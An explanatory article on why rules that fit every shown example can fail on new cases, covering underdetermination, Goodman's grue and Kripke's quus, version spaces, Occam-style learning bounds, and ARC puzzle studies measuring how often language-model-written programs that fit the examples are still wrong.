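# Why a rule that fits every example can still be wrong: overfitting from few examples in people and language models

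## What it means for a rule to fit the examples and fail on new cases

Overfitting from few examples means proposing a rule that gives the right answer on every example seen so far but a wrong answer on a later case of the same task. People make this error, and so do language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. For example, it can happen when a new clerk infers an office's filing system from the first few folders, or when a programmer pastes some inputs and outputs into a chatbot and asks for the function that connects them.

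A task with short lists of numbers is enough to show it. The solver, who may be a person or a model, sees three lists, each with its correct output:

- [9, 2, 4] gives 9
- [7, 1, 5] gives 7
- [8, 3, 6] gives 8

"Take the first number", "take the largest number" and "take the only number above 6" all work for the three original lists. On a new list, [2, 6, 4], "take the first number" gives 2 and "take the largest number" gives 6. "Take the only number above 6" gives no answer, because no number in the list exceeds 6. At most one of these rules can be right, and the three original lists don't show which.

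### The terms, applied to the lists

A *shown example* is a case that the solver sees, with its correct answer, before proposing a rule. Here, the shown examples are the three original lists with their outputs. A *candidate rule* is any rule that a person or model has proposed, right or wrong. The *intended rule* is the one that produced the answers, or that the person who set the task had in mind. Suppose the intended rule here is "take the largest". The solver does not know this, and someone with "take the first" in mind could have written the same three examples.

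A rule is *consistent* if it gives the correct answer on every shown example. One wrong answer rules it out. "Take the last number" fails on the first list, where it gives 4. "Take the only odd number" works on the first list but fails on [7, 1, 5], which has three odd numbers. "Take the largest odd number" works on two lists but fails on the last, where it gives 3 instead of 8. But "take the first", "take the largest" and "take the only number above 6" fit every list. These rules are all consistent with the shown examples but disagree on other cases, a situation called *underdetermination*. There is a proof that some rival to the intended rule always remains.

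Two rules count as rivals only if they give different outputs for at least one input. "Sort the list from high to low and take the first entry" and "take the largest" give the same output on every list, so they count as the same rule here.

A *held-out case* is a case with a known answer that the person setting the task kept back while the solver was forming a rule. If the setter kept back [2, 6, 4] with its answer, 6, then checking "take the first" against it exposes the mistake. Some held-out cases are much more useful than others, as a few more lists make clear:

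| New list | Take the first | Take the largest | Take the only number above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 6, 4] | 2 | 6 | no answer |
| [5, 1, 4] | 5 | 5 | no answer |
| [3, 5, 8] | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| [9, 8, 1] | 9 | 9 | no answer (two numbers qualify) |

A setter who had kept back only [5, 1, 4] would have caught the error in "take the only number above 6" but missed the one in "take the first". Keeping back only [3, 5, 8] would have caught the error in "take the first" but missed the one in "take the only number above 6".

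A *false positive* is a candidate rule that fits the shown examples but gives a wrong answer, or no answer, on a new case. If the intended rule is "take the largest", then "take the first" is a false positive, and a solver who proposes it has overfitted. If the setter had meant "take the first", "take the largest" would be the false positive. Identifying a false positive therefore requires a further case or some knowledge of what the setter meant, because the rule and the shown examples are not enough.

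Whether a rule is wrong also depends on which cases belong to the task. If the lists are results from a contest in which the highest score wins, and the organisers always write the winner's score first, "take the first" never goes wrong, and it makes no practical difference which of the two rules the solver has learned. "Take the first" fails when the solver gets a list with the largest number somewhere else. A rule can therefore be safe over one range of cases and a false positive over a wider one, and the examples do not show where the safe range ends.

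### Two senses of overfitting

In statistics and machine learning, by contrast, overfitting usually means fitting a rule to the noise in the data. For example, suppose a spring stretches 2 cm for every weight hung on it, and a student with a slightly shaky hand measures 2.1 cm with one weight, 3.9 with two, 6.2 with three and 7.8 with four. The straight line "2 cm per weight" misses every reading by a millimetre or two. A cubic curve has four adjustable numbers and can pass through all four readings exactly, but it then predicts 7.5 cm for five weights. That is less than the student measured for four, and the true figure is 10 cm. The curve is wrong because it fitted the noise, which here is the measurement error from the student's shaky hand.

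Textbooks describe the same problem on a larger scale, in which a model is flexible enough to reproduce the errors scattered through a big dataset along with the pattern. The standard remedies are therefore to tolerate small misses, prefer a model with fewer adjustable numbers, or collect more readings so that the errors average out.

These remedies work poorly for the lists. The shown examples contain no noise, since 9 is the right answer for [9, 2, 4]. All three rules fit perfectly, so there are no misses to tolerate. More examples help only if the rules give different answers on them. Another hundred lists that all began with their largest number would not help us choose between "take the first" and "take the largest".

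Preferring the simplest rule that fits the examples can lead to the wrong one. In Python, if the list is named `x`, "take the first" is `x[0]`, which is four characters long, and "take the largest" is `max(x)`, which is six. When the intended rule is "take the largest", the wrong rule is the simpler one. A preference for simplicity does count against "take the only number above 6", which is longer to write and contains an arbitrary threshold, but it can't reliably pick out the intended rule from among the short ones.

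Both kinds of overfitting give good results on the cases already seen and worse results on new ones. From here on, "overfitting" means overfitting from few examples unless otherwise noted.

### Right rule, wrong answer

A solver can also get a new case wrong despite knowing the right rule. Someone who says "take the largest" and then answers 27 for [12, 31, 27] has misapplied the rule, which is not overfitting. Conversely, a solver who believes the rule is "take the first" will answer 5 for [5, 1, 4] and be correct, because the first number is also the largest.

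A solver can misapply a rule, so whether an answer is right does not show whether the rule is right. To tell a wrong rule from a misapplied one, an experimenter has to get the rule from the solver, in words or as a computer program, and apply it independently. A program is convenient because the computer carries it out the same way every time. For example, `x[0]` returns the first number in any non-empty list, so if that output is wrong, the rule is wrong.

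The distinction matters more as the rules get longer. Few people will misapply "take the largest" to three numbers, but a rule that involves finding shapes in a large picture, reflecting some of them and recolouring the result offers many chances for mistakes. Many experiments on rule learning use similar tasks.

### ARC puzzles

The best known of these tasks come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each an input and its output, and must produce the output for a new input. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to solve the puzzles by computer, there are typically three to five pairs, the grids measure up to about 30 by 30 cells, and there are ten colours. The solver gets two attempts,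 and an answer earns credit only if every cell is right.

In the terms above, the pairs are the shown examples, and the new input with its hidden output is a held-out case. With two attempts, a solver who has noticed two rules that fit the pairs can submit the output of each.

One puzzle that Vahdati and colleagues reproduce has only two examples. The input grids contain straight red line segments, and the outputs have a cyan diamond around each segment, symmetric about the red line. The solver has to draw the diamonds on a new grid with red segments.

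A false positive could get into a puzzle of this type if the examples were too similar. If all the red segments stood upright, "colour the cells to the left and right of the red" would fit the examples, and so would "colour the cells on both sides of the line". The two rules would give different answers for a horizontal segment. If all the segments had the same length, the examples could not show whether the width of the diamond depends on length. A careful puzzle writer varies such things, but cannot vary everything in two or three examples.

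Assumptions shared by the writer and the solver close the remaining gap. Chollet designed the puzzles to need only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that the world contains objects, along with basic geometry and counting. Even with these assumptions, Vahdati and colleagues point out, some grids allow more than one plausible division into objects, and a solver who divides a grid differently will come up with different candidate rules.

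Decent evidence suggests that people can nonetheless find the intended rules. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on a competition built around the puzzles, two people attempted the private evaluation puzzles of the original set, now known as ARC-AGI-1. They scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every one. A harder set in the same format, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. Between two and ten members of the public attempted each of its puzzles, and the organisers kept only those that at least two people had solved independently.

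This checks the puzzles as well as the people, because if two strangers arrive at the same hidden grid, the examples plus ordinary human assumptions are probably enough to work it out. Many attempts still fail. The average participant solved 60% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles they tried, according to Vahdati and colleagues. Their survey describes ARC-AGI-2 as having more steps per puzzle than the older set, rules that change with context, and subtler differences between the correct solution and plausible wrong ones. These subtler differences make ARC-AGI-2 a fairly direct test of whether a solver can avoid false positives.

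The organisers also face overfitting in a sense closer to the textbook one. Anyone can download the public puzzles, so a developer can tune a system to them, deliberately or not, and get a score that does not carry over to new puzzles. ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that maintains the benchmark, therefore takes its official scores for commercial models from a "semi-private" set that it does not publish. It accepts an outside developer's score on ARC-AGI-2 only if the public and semi-private results are within 3 percentage points of each other. For ARC-AGI-1, where the public puzzles are easier, it allows a gap of 10 points. Each puzzle's hidden output grid guards against a rule that fits only that puzzle's pairs, and withholding whole puzzles also guards against a system that has learned the puzzle collection.

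In the official tests of both sets, a model receives the puzzle and returns a grid, by default without tools such as code execution. The official score counts correct grids, whatever rule the model used, so a lost point may come from a wrong rule or from a mistake in applying the right one.

By that measure the best models now solve nearly everything. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, in its listing up to late November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and several versions of Google's Gemini 4 all stand at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-6.2 has 95.8%, the highest score among the models listed since the start of October, with one version of Gemini 4 at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. Smaller models are well behind: Claude Haiku 5.5 has 89.0% on the first set and 61.3% on the second. (There is also an ARC-AGI-3, which consists of interactive games.)

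The change has been quick. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the harder set, reports that in late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1 using a very large amount of computation. Experiments from that period tested models that have since been replaced, so their error rates are better evidence of how the error happens than of how often the newest models make it.

The problem remains despite the new scores. Puzzle writers and human testers have checked that the examples in an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle lead people to the intended rule. Nobody has checked the three examples that a programmer types into a chatbot. If those examples fit both "take the first" and "take the largest", even a very capable model has to guess which rule the programmer meant.

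A solver comes to trust "take the first" in steps. Several candidate rules fit the lists, and the solver settles on one, perhaps without noticing the others. The solver then either doesn't test it or tests it on a list like [5, 1, 4], where the wrong rule and the right one give the same answer. The candidates come first because, if enough examples could narrow them to one, there would be nothing to choose between and little to test.

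## Why a few examples always leave several rules standing

No matter how many examples a solver has seen, more than one rule fits them all, and these rules give different answers on at least one unseen case. The only exception is when the examples include every possible case.

### How to build a rival

Suppose the shown examples are pairs of numbers: 1 gives 2, 2 gives 4 and 3 gives 6. The obvious rule is "double it", or 2x. To build a rival, add a term that equals zero at every shown input:

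2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

Here c can be any number. When x is 1, the bracket (x − 1) is zero, so the added term is zero and the rule gives 2. The other two brackets make the term zero when x is 2 or 3. At x = 4 the brackets are 3, 2 and 1, which multiply to 6, so the rule gives 8 + 6c. Setting c to 2 makes the answer 20, and setting it to 1/6 makes it 9. With the right choice of c, the rule can give any answer at x = 4 and still fit every example.

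A fourth pair, 4 gives 8, removes all these rivals, because only c = 0 fits it. But adding another bracket creates new rivals. The rule 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) fits all four pairs for any value of c and gives 10 + 24c at x = 5. The same method works for a hundred pairs, with one bracket for each pair.

A cruder version works for tasks without a formula. The rule "take the largest, except that [2, 6, 4] gives 5" fits the three original lists from the previous section. The general proof works the same way. Changing any consistent rule's answer for a case not among the shown examples produces a different rule that still fits them all.

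A complicated formula is sometimes the right one, even when it looks as contrived as the cubic or the list with an exception. One example is the number of regions inside a circle when straight lines join every pair of points marked on it and no three lines cross at the same spot. One point gives 1 region, two give 2, three give 4, four give 8 and five give 16, so the number seems to double each time. But six points give 31, and the correct formula for n points is (n⁴ − 6n³ + 23n² − 18n + 24)/24.

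*How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* (Norton, 2004) traces this worry to David Hume, who pointed out in 1748 that although bread has always nourished us, it is not guaranteed to keep doing so. In 1874 Jevons collected number patterns, some of which continued beyond the examples shown while others broke down.

### Counting the rules that remain

When a task has a limited number of possible cases, we can count the rival rules. Suppose a new clerk is trying to work out an office's filing system. Each folder is urgent or not, paid or unpaid, foreign or domestic, and signed or unsigned, so there are 2⁴, or 16, kinds of folder. A rule for what goes in the top drawer either includes or excludes each kind, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible rules.

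Each new kind of folder that the clerk sees filed eliminates half of the remaining rules, so five different kinds leave 2¹¹, or 2,048. For any kind the clerk hasn't seen, exactly 1,024 of these rules give yes and 1,024 give no, because each rule can be paired with one that gives the opposite answer for that kind and the same answer for every other kind. Both rules in each pair fit the five examples. Even after the clerk has seen fifteen kinds, two rules remain, and they disagree about the sixteenth.

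This is a small version of the no-free-lunch result in machine learning. Averaged over all 65,536 rules, every method of guessing does equally well on unseen cases. A clerk who looks for a pattern and follows it, one who guesses the opposite and one who tosses a coin will each get an average of 5.5 of the 11 unseen kinds right. In lecture notes, Riddle (1999) concludes that a learner with no prior assumptions about the rule has no rational basis for classifying any unseen case.

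The calculation depends on treating all the rules as equally likely. That is a choice of *prior*, meaning how plausible a solver takes each rule to be before seeing any examples. An even prior sounds neutral, but it amounts to assuming that the cases already seen carry no information about the others. Bradley (2020), in *Naturalness as a Constraint on Priors*, shows this with two emeralds, each of which may be green or blue:

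| First emerald | Second emerald | Even prior | Prior that favours matching colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | green | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| green | blue | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| blue | green | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| blue | blue | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Seeing that the first emerald is green rules out the two bottom rows. With the even prior, the chance that the second is green is still 1/2. With the prior that favours matching colours, it rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the solver has learned something. The no-free-lunch theorem applies in full only to a solver who expects no pattern, and few tasks that people care about lack one, so learning from examples can still work.

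### Green, grue, plus and quus

A preference for matching cases helps only a solver who knows what counts as a match. In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard that is to pin down, using an invented word, "grue". Choose some future moment and name it t. A thing is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. (Grue things don't change colour at t. The definition sorts them by when someone first examines them.)

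Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, sets out the resulting problem with 1,000 emeralds. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Before t, people examine 1,000 emeralds and find that all of them are green.
2. By the definition, all 1,000 are also grue.
3. A generalisation gains support from its instances.
4. So the 1,000 emeralds support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally.
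5. If all emeralds are grue, any emerald that nobody examines before t is blue.
6. So the same 1,000 stones give equal support to the prediction that the next emerald, first examined after t, will be green and to the prediction that it will be blue.

The conclusion is absurd. Since the emeralds are green and the definition of grue is clear enough, the error is probably in step 3, which has other counterexamples too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, one piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but one man in a room who is a third son does not support the claim that every man in the room is a third son. Two generalisations can have the same grammatical form even though only one of them gains support from its instances.

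Like the cubic above, grue matches the ordinary rule on everything seen so far and departs from it later. But grue is a single word, so "all emeralds are grue" is as short and tidy as "all emeralds are green", and a test based only on the form of a sentence can't separate them.

In a 1982 book about the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke raised the same difficulty for a rule that someone already follows. Suppose a person who has only added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that the right answer is 5, because by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", a rule that adds two numbers if both are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All of the person's earlier sums fit both rules.

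The sceptic allows the person perfect memory and lets them cite any fact about their past behaviour or state of mind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022). An instruction learned at school, such as "count the two heaps together", does not help, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" so that it means something different for large heaps. The person's disposition to answer with the sum does not help either, because some numbers are too long for anyone to take in, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers.

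The emerald example concerns what will happen next, while the quus example concerns what somebody meant. Both matter for a solver, since the intended rule may be whatever the setter had in mind. If the setter of the three lists explains that the rule is "take the largest", the solver still has to interpret "largest". In practice a shared language makes this easy, and Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything by their words "insane and intolerable". But philosophers still disagree about what makes the ordinary interpretation correct.

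### Whether the rivals are more complicated

One reply is that grue and quus are needlessly complicated. "Grue" involves a date and joins two colours with an "or", and quus has an extra clause. A solver could measure each rule's *description length*, the number of symbols or bits needed to write it in a given language, and prefer the shorter rule. That would eliminate grue, quus and the cubic.

Goodman answered that which words need a date in their definitions depends on the language you start with. He defined "bleen" as the reverse of grue, so that a thing is bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define "green" as "grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t". In their language, "green" is the word with a date and an "or" in its definition.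 The two sets of definitions have the same form, so any purely formal test that favours green in English will favour grue in the other language.

The choice of language changes the predictions. Bradley's second prior gave extra weight to emeralds of matching colours. Speakers of the other language could likewise give extra weight to pairs that are both grue or both bleen. If t falls between the two examinations, a green emerald followed by a blue one matches in their language because both are grue. That pair gets a probability of 1/3, and two green emeralds get only 1/6. After one green emerald, the chance that the next is green falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

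Real programming languages also differ in which rule is shorter. "Take the first" is shorter than "take the largest" in Python, but longer in SQL, a language for querying databases. The rows of an SQL table have no built-in order, so a table of our lists needs an extra column, say `pos`, to record each number's position. "Take the largest" is then `SELECT MAX(v) FROM t`, at 20 characters, and "take the first" is `SELECT v FROM t WHERE pos=1`, at 27. Given the same three examples, a solver who always prefers the shorter rule will choose "take the first" in Python and "take the largest" in SQL.

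The shortest descriptions of a rule in two general-purpose programming languages can differ in length by at most the length of a translator program, however long the rule is, because a program written in one language will run in the other if a translator comes with it. This limit is reassuring when the rules and the data are large, but it helps little when the rules are a few characters long, because any translator is far longer than the difference between them.

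Goodman chose "green" over "grue" because "green" is better *entrenched*. People have used it in a great many past predictions and have used "grue" in almost none. This criterion gives the right verdict on emeralds, but it makes the choice depend on the history of human language. It also doesn't help with the lists, because "first" and "largest" are both thoroughly entrenched. Under Goodman's theory, when two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence and neither has the better entrenched vocabulary, a solver is not entitled to project either of them to new cases.

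Other philosophers think the difference lies in the world. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, held that some properties are *natural*, meaning roughly that they mark real similarities between things, and that physics discovers the most basic ones. Lewis agreed that simplicity is a worthless guide if theories can use any vocabulary. A theorist could invent a predicate, F, that applies to everything in a world where a given theory is true, and then state the whole theory as "everything is F". Lewis therefore proposed comparing the simplicity of theories only after writing them in words for perfectly natural properties. Green is then simpler than grue, and quus is "worse by a disjunction" than plus.

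A solver also needs a reason to expect natural rules to be true. Bradley points out that Lewis assumed, without defending it, that it was more reasonable to believe emeralds green than grue. Bradley argues that more natural hypotheses should have higher priors, but admits that the case rests mostly on the failings of the alternatives. The philosopher Theodore Sider raised another difficulty in 1995, which is that green is a long way from basic physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, both green and grue may need infinitely long definitions in terms of perfectly natural properties, in which case they would rank equally on a count of symbols.

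Pruss (2021) concludes that induction should start from properties that are natural for us, meaning ones we can observe directly, such as green. Bradley considers a similar proposal from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and finds it too subjective. Under that proposal, a person who suddenly grew infrared receptors would have to change their priors about the world for that reason alone. This objection has some force when the rule belongs to nature, but much less when a person made up the task, because the properties that seem basic to people are then good evidence of what that person had in mind.

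Norton denies that green and grue are symmetrical, because other facts usually distinguish them. For example, green emeralds reflect light of about the same wavelength whenever someone examines them, and grue ones do not. A defender of grue can restore the symmetry by redefining "wavelength" in the same grue-like way, and then the rest of physics. But Norton argues that the two versions of science may well then describe the same facts in different notation, which would leave nothing for a theory of induction to decide.

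Norton's argument works well against grue because people know so much else about coloured stones. A solver with three lists and no background knowledge has no such facts. Naturalness and entrenchment rule out rules like grue and the cubics, but they don't resolve the underdetermination that causes most trouble in practice. They give no reason to prefer "take the first" over "take the largest", because both are ordinary rules that people use every day.

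### Restricting the rules in advance

A few examples can single out one rule if the solver already knows that the rule belongs to a limited class. If the rule for the number pairs must be a straight line, ax + b, then two pairs (1 gives 2, 2 gives 4) are enough to fix a = 2 and b = 0, and the third isn't needed. The rival rules that fit all three pairs are excluded because they contain x³.

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell called the set of permitted rules that fit the examples the *version space*. To find it, the solver starts with every permitted rule and crosses out those that give a wrong answer on any example. If only one rule remains, the solver adopts it. If several remain, the solver can still answer a new case if they all agree on it, even without knowing which rule is right.

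The clerk can do this by hand. Suppose the clerk assumes that the top-drawer rule is a conjunction, a list of requirements that a folder must meet all at once, such as "urgent and foreign" or "unpaid". For each of the four features, a conjunction can require one value, require the other or ignore the feature, which makes 3⁴, or 81, rules. "Nothing goes in the top drawer" brings the total to 82. Let the intended rule be "urgent and foreign", and let the clerk see four folders:

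| Folder | Top drawer? | Conjunctions left | Unrestricted rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | | 82 | 65,536 |
| urgent, paid, foreign, signed | yes | 16 | 32,768 |
| urgent, unpaid, foreign, unsigned | yes | 4 | 16,384 |
| not urgent, paid, foreign, signed | no | 2 | 8,192 |
| urgent, paid, domestic, signed | no | 1 | 4,096 |

The first folder went in the top drawer, so a conjunction that fits it can require only things that are true of that folder. Each of the four features is either required or ignored, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 rules. The unpaid, unsigned folder also went in the top drawer, so payment and signature can't be requirements. That leaves "urgent and foreign", "urgent", "foreign" and "everything goes in the top drawer". The folder that wasn't urgent stayed out, which eliminates "foreign" and "everything". The domestic folder eliminates "urgent", so only "urgent and foreign"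 remains.

These four folders are a *characteristic sample* for "urgent and foreign", a set of examples that leads the solver to that rule and keeps the solver there however many more correct examples arrive. For a solver who works by crossing out rules, this means every other permitted rule fails on at least one example in the set. No three folders would have been enough, and neither would four badly chosen ones. For example, there are exactly four kinds of urgent foreign folder, and a clerk who saw only those four go into the top drawer would still have four conjunctions to choose from.

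The certainty in the third column comes from the assumption that the rule is a conjunction. Machine learning researchers call this kind of assumption an *inductive bias*. Riddle's notes describe the bias of Mitchell's method as the assumption that the target concept is in the given hypothesis space, meaning that the intended rule is among those permitted. François Chollet's decision to build ARC puzzles from core knowledge has a similar effect, though it defines the permitted rules only loosely.

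Suppose the office's rule was really "urgent and foreign, or else unpaid and domestic". All four folders in the table would have gone where they did. The clerk would have crossed out 81 of the 82 conjunctions, settled on the last one with complete confidence, and misfiled the next unpaid domestic folder. Seeing where that folder belonged would eliminate the last conjunction and show that the clerk was wrong to assume the rule was a conjunction. Until then, the clerk would have the same four examples and the same surviving rule whether or not that assumption was right.

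## How much a perfect match with the examples proves

Suppose someone draws lists of three different numbers at random, and the intended rule is "take the largest". The largest number comes first in a third of such lists on average, so "take the first" has a 1/3 chance of fitting one list by luck. The chance that it fits three lists is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27, or just under 4%.

"Take the only number above 6" is more likely to fit by chance. If the numbers run from 1 to 9, 45 of the 84 possible combinations contain exactly one number above 6, and that number is also the largest. The rule therefore fits three random lists in a row about 15% of the time.

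The 1/27 is the chance, before anyone draws the lists, that they will fail to show "take the first" is wrong if it is wrong, not the chance that it is wrong given that it fits them. Our three lists all happen to begin with their largest number, so both rules give the same outputs. A solver who found the two rules equally plausible beforehand still has no reason to favour either one.

A solver may also consider more than one wrong rule. "Take the first", "take the second" and "take the third" each have a 1/27 chance of fitting three random lists. No two of them can fit the same list, so the chance that one of them fits all three lists is 3/27, or 1/9.

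### A bound on lucky survivors

The same reasoning works for any number of rules. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's razor*, used the idea to connect short rules with learning. They showed that a solver who can quickly find a nearly shortest rule consistent with the examples will learn in a sense that Leslie Valiant had defined in 1984: with high probability, the rule will be wrong on only a small share of new cases. The simplest version of the underlying bound takes four steps:

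1. Let H be the set of rules that the solver might propose, and |H| the number of them. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a share ε of the cases that can come up.
2. A bad rule fits one random example with probability less than 1 − ε.
3. If the examples are independent, a bad rule fits m of them with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ.
4. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ.

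Take the 2²⁰ rules (about a million) that someone could write in exactly 20 bits. Suppose the solver can live with a rule that is wrong on up to 10% of cases, and wants to be 95% sure that nothing worse has survived. Then 2²⁰ × 0.9ᵐ must be no more than 0.05, which takes 161 examples. (Textbooks often replace 1 − ε with the slightly larger e^(−ε), which is easier to rearrange and gives 169.)

With three examples, the bound is 2²⁰ × 0.9³, or about 764,000. No probability exceeds 1, so the bound is useless here. But if each of the million rules were wrong on exactly 10% of cases, about 764,000 would fit all three examples on average.

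The number of examples grows slowly with the number of rules:

| Rules the solver might propose | Examples needed (10% error, 95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| One rule, chosen beforehand | 29 |
| The filing clerk's 82 conjunctions | 71 |
| 2²⁰ rules | 161 |
| All six-character strings, such as `max(x)` (95⁶, about 735 billion) | 288 |

Doubling the number of possible rules adds only six or seven to the number of examples needed. Each extra bit of description length doubles the number of rules that someone could write, so it adds the same six or seven. The clerk in the previous section found the right conjunction with just four folders because they were well chosen. The 71 folders in the table arrive at random, so there have to be enough of them to allow for an unlucky draw.

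### What the bound assumes

The bound applies only if the new cases come from the same source as the examples. If contest organisers always write the winner's score first, the bound covers only further lists from those organisers. It doesn't cover grue either, because no sample of emeralds examined before time t includes one first examined after t. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, a philosophy paper, adds that the setting assumes examples without noise. It also says that key passages in the original papers could easily lead readers to think their authors saw the mathematics as relevant to justifying Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories.

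Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, objects to the idea that such results explain or prove Occam's razor. One difficulty is that the derivation counts the rules but never uses their length. A million rules of a thousand pages each would get the same guarantee as a million short ones, as long as someone had listed them before seeing the examples. Short rules get a better bound only because there are few of them.

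The solver also has to choose the list of rules before seeing the examples. Otherwise the solver could write a program that stores the three shown inputs with their outputs and returns 0 for everything else. That program is certain to fit the examples, so fitting them is no evidence that it's right. Contest organisers have to guard against such programs, which is why *ARC-GEN* (2025) describes generating hundreds of new examples for each ARC puzzle.

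### How much one example can reveal

Three lists can't narrow the candidate rules very far. If each list has three numbers and every rule picks one of them, there are only 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible sets of answers, so among any 28 such rules, at least two must agree on all three lists.

Yes-or-no answers give even less information. Each carries at most one bit on average, so it can't be expected to do better than halve the possibilities. If 2²⁰ rules are equally likely, finding the right one takes at least 20 yes-or-no answers on average. A single answer can still rule out more than half the possibilities. The clerk's first folder cut the conjunctions from 82 to 16, because most of them would have kept that folder out of the top drawer. If the answer had been no, 66 would have remained.

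A coloured grid can give far more information than a short list. Even a 3 × 3 grid with ten colours has a billion possible versions, which is about 30 bits. Suppose that each wrong rule in a set of 2²⁰ has a one in a thousand chance of reproducing a whole output grid by luck. Its chance of matching three grids is then one in a billion, and the chance that any of the million or so rules matches all three is at most about 0.001. This is how three pairs of grids can be enough for an ARC puzzle when three short lists are too few to identify a rule.

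Large outputs don't help expose a rule that is wrong only on rare inputs. In the ARC puzzle with diamonds around red line segments, suppose each grid has one segment, only one segment in 50 is horizontal, and a solver's rule is wrong only on horizontal segments. The rule gets every cell right in all the other grids, so it matches three random examples 94% of the time.

Such an error can go unnoticed even in a much larger test. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) examines small neural networks whose computations people can read as programs. One was trained to label each number in a list with how many times it appears. It got everything right on a sampled test set but failed on a list of seven 4s, even though the length and symbols were permitted. If each of the seven entries is equally likely to be any of eight numbers, that list comes up about once in two million.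 Adding training examples with larger counts produced programs that were right on every input in the range the researchers checked.

### Writing many programs and keeping those that fit

A computer can check a program against a few examples almost instantly, and a language model can write programs by the hundred. The propose-and-filter method combines the two: a model writes many programs, and a computer keeps those that reproduce the shown examples. Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothesis Search*, applied it to ARC puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-4, as follows:

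1. GPT-4 reads the shown examples and writes 64 guesses at the rule in English.
2. GPT-4 condenses the 64 guesses into eight.
3. For each of the eight, GPT-4 writes eight Python programs.
4. A computer runs the programs on the shown inputs. If a program reproduces every output, it goes on to produce the answer for the new input.
5. If none of the programs for a guess passes, GPT-4 sees what went wrong, such as an error message or an incorrect grid beside the correct one, and revises them. This happens up to three times.
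6. If there is still no program that fits, the one that reproduces the most examples supplies the answer.

This method solved 30% of 100 puzzles from the original ARC set, and 24% without the revision rounds. GPT-4 solved 17% when it wrote the output grids directly. Wang and colleagues report that programs that fitted all the shown examples "almost always" gave the right output for the new input.

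The main difficulty in 2023 was getting a program to fit the examples at all. GPT-4's 64 guesses per puzzle included a correct one for only 49 of the 100 puzzles. Even when a person picked out the correct guess, GPT-4 turned only 33 of those 49 into correct programs.

### How often the surviving programs are wrong

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, measured how often a program that fits every example is still wrong. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to write Python programs for ARC puzzles, and had it write up to 2,048 for each of 400 puzzles. About 9% of the programs that fitted the examples gave a wrong answer on the new input. About half of these wrong programs were for puzzles where most of the programs that fitted the examples were right, so a majority vote among those programs would have given the correct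 answer.

One of the false positives counts the purple cells in a grid and colours the shape yellow if there are up to 10, green for 11 to 20, red for 21 to 30 and orange for more. Like "take the only number above 6", it fits because its thresholds happen to separate the examples correctly. Another finds single-coloured squares of 5 × 5 cells and paints them yellow, so it would not recolour a 4 × 4 square.

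Two papers from November 2026 found higher false-positive rates on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) had Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, work out an answer grid and then write a program for the transformation. Of 344 programs, 98 fitted every shown example, and 76 of those were right on the new input, a false-positive rate of 22%. With a fine-tuned version of the model and a shorter limit on its reasoning, 37 of 172 programs fitted every example and 27 of those were right, a false-positive rate of 27%.

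In *The Price of an Explanation*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to write programs for 120 puzzles. They found at least one program that fitted the examples for 106 puzzles, but their best program-writing method solved only 68. So on at least 38 of the 106 (36%), a program fitted the examples but the method did not get the right answer. Choosing the wrong program from those that fitted was only part of the problem, because when the model wrote 16 programs per puzzle, at least 30 puzzles had programs that fitted the examples but none that was also right on the new inputs.

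| Study | Puzzles | Model | Wrong despite fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4 | Very few programs |
| Li and colleagues | ARC-AGI-1 | Llama 3.1 8B, trained on similar puzzles | About 9% of programs |
| Nguyen and Trinh | ARC-AGI-2 | Qwen3.8-27B | 22% and 27% of programs |
| Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | At least 36% of puzzles |

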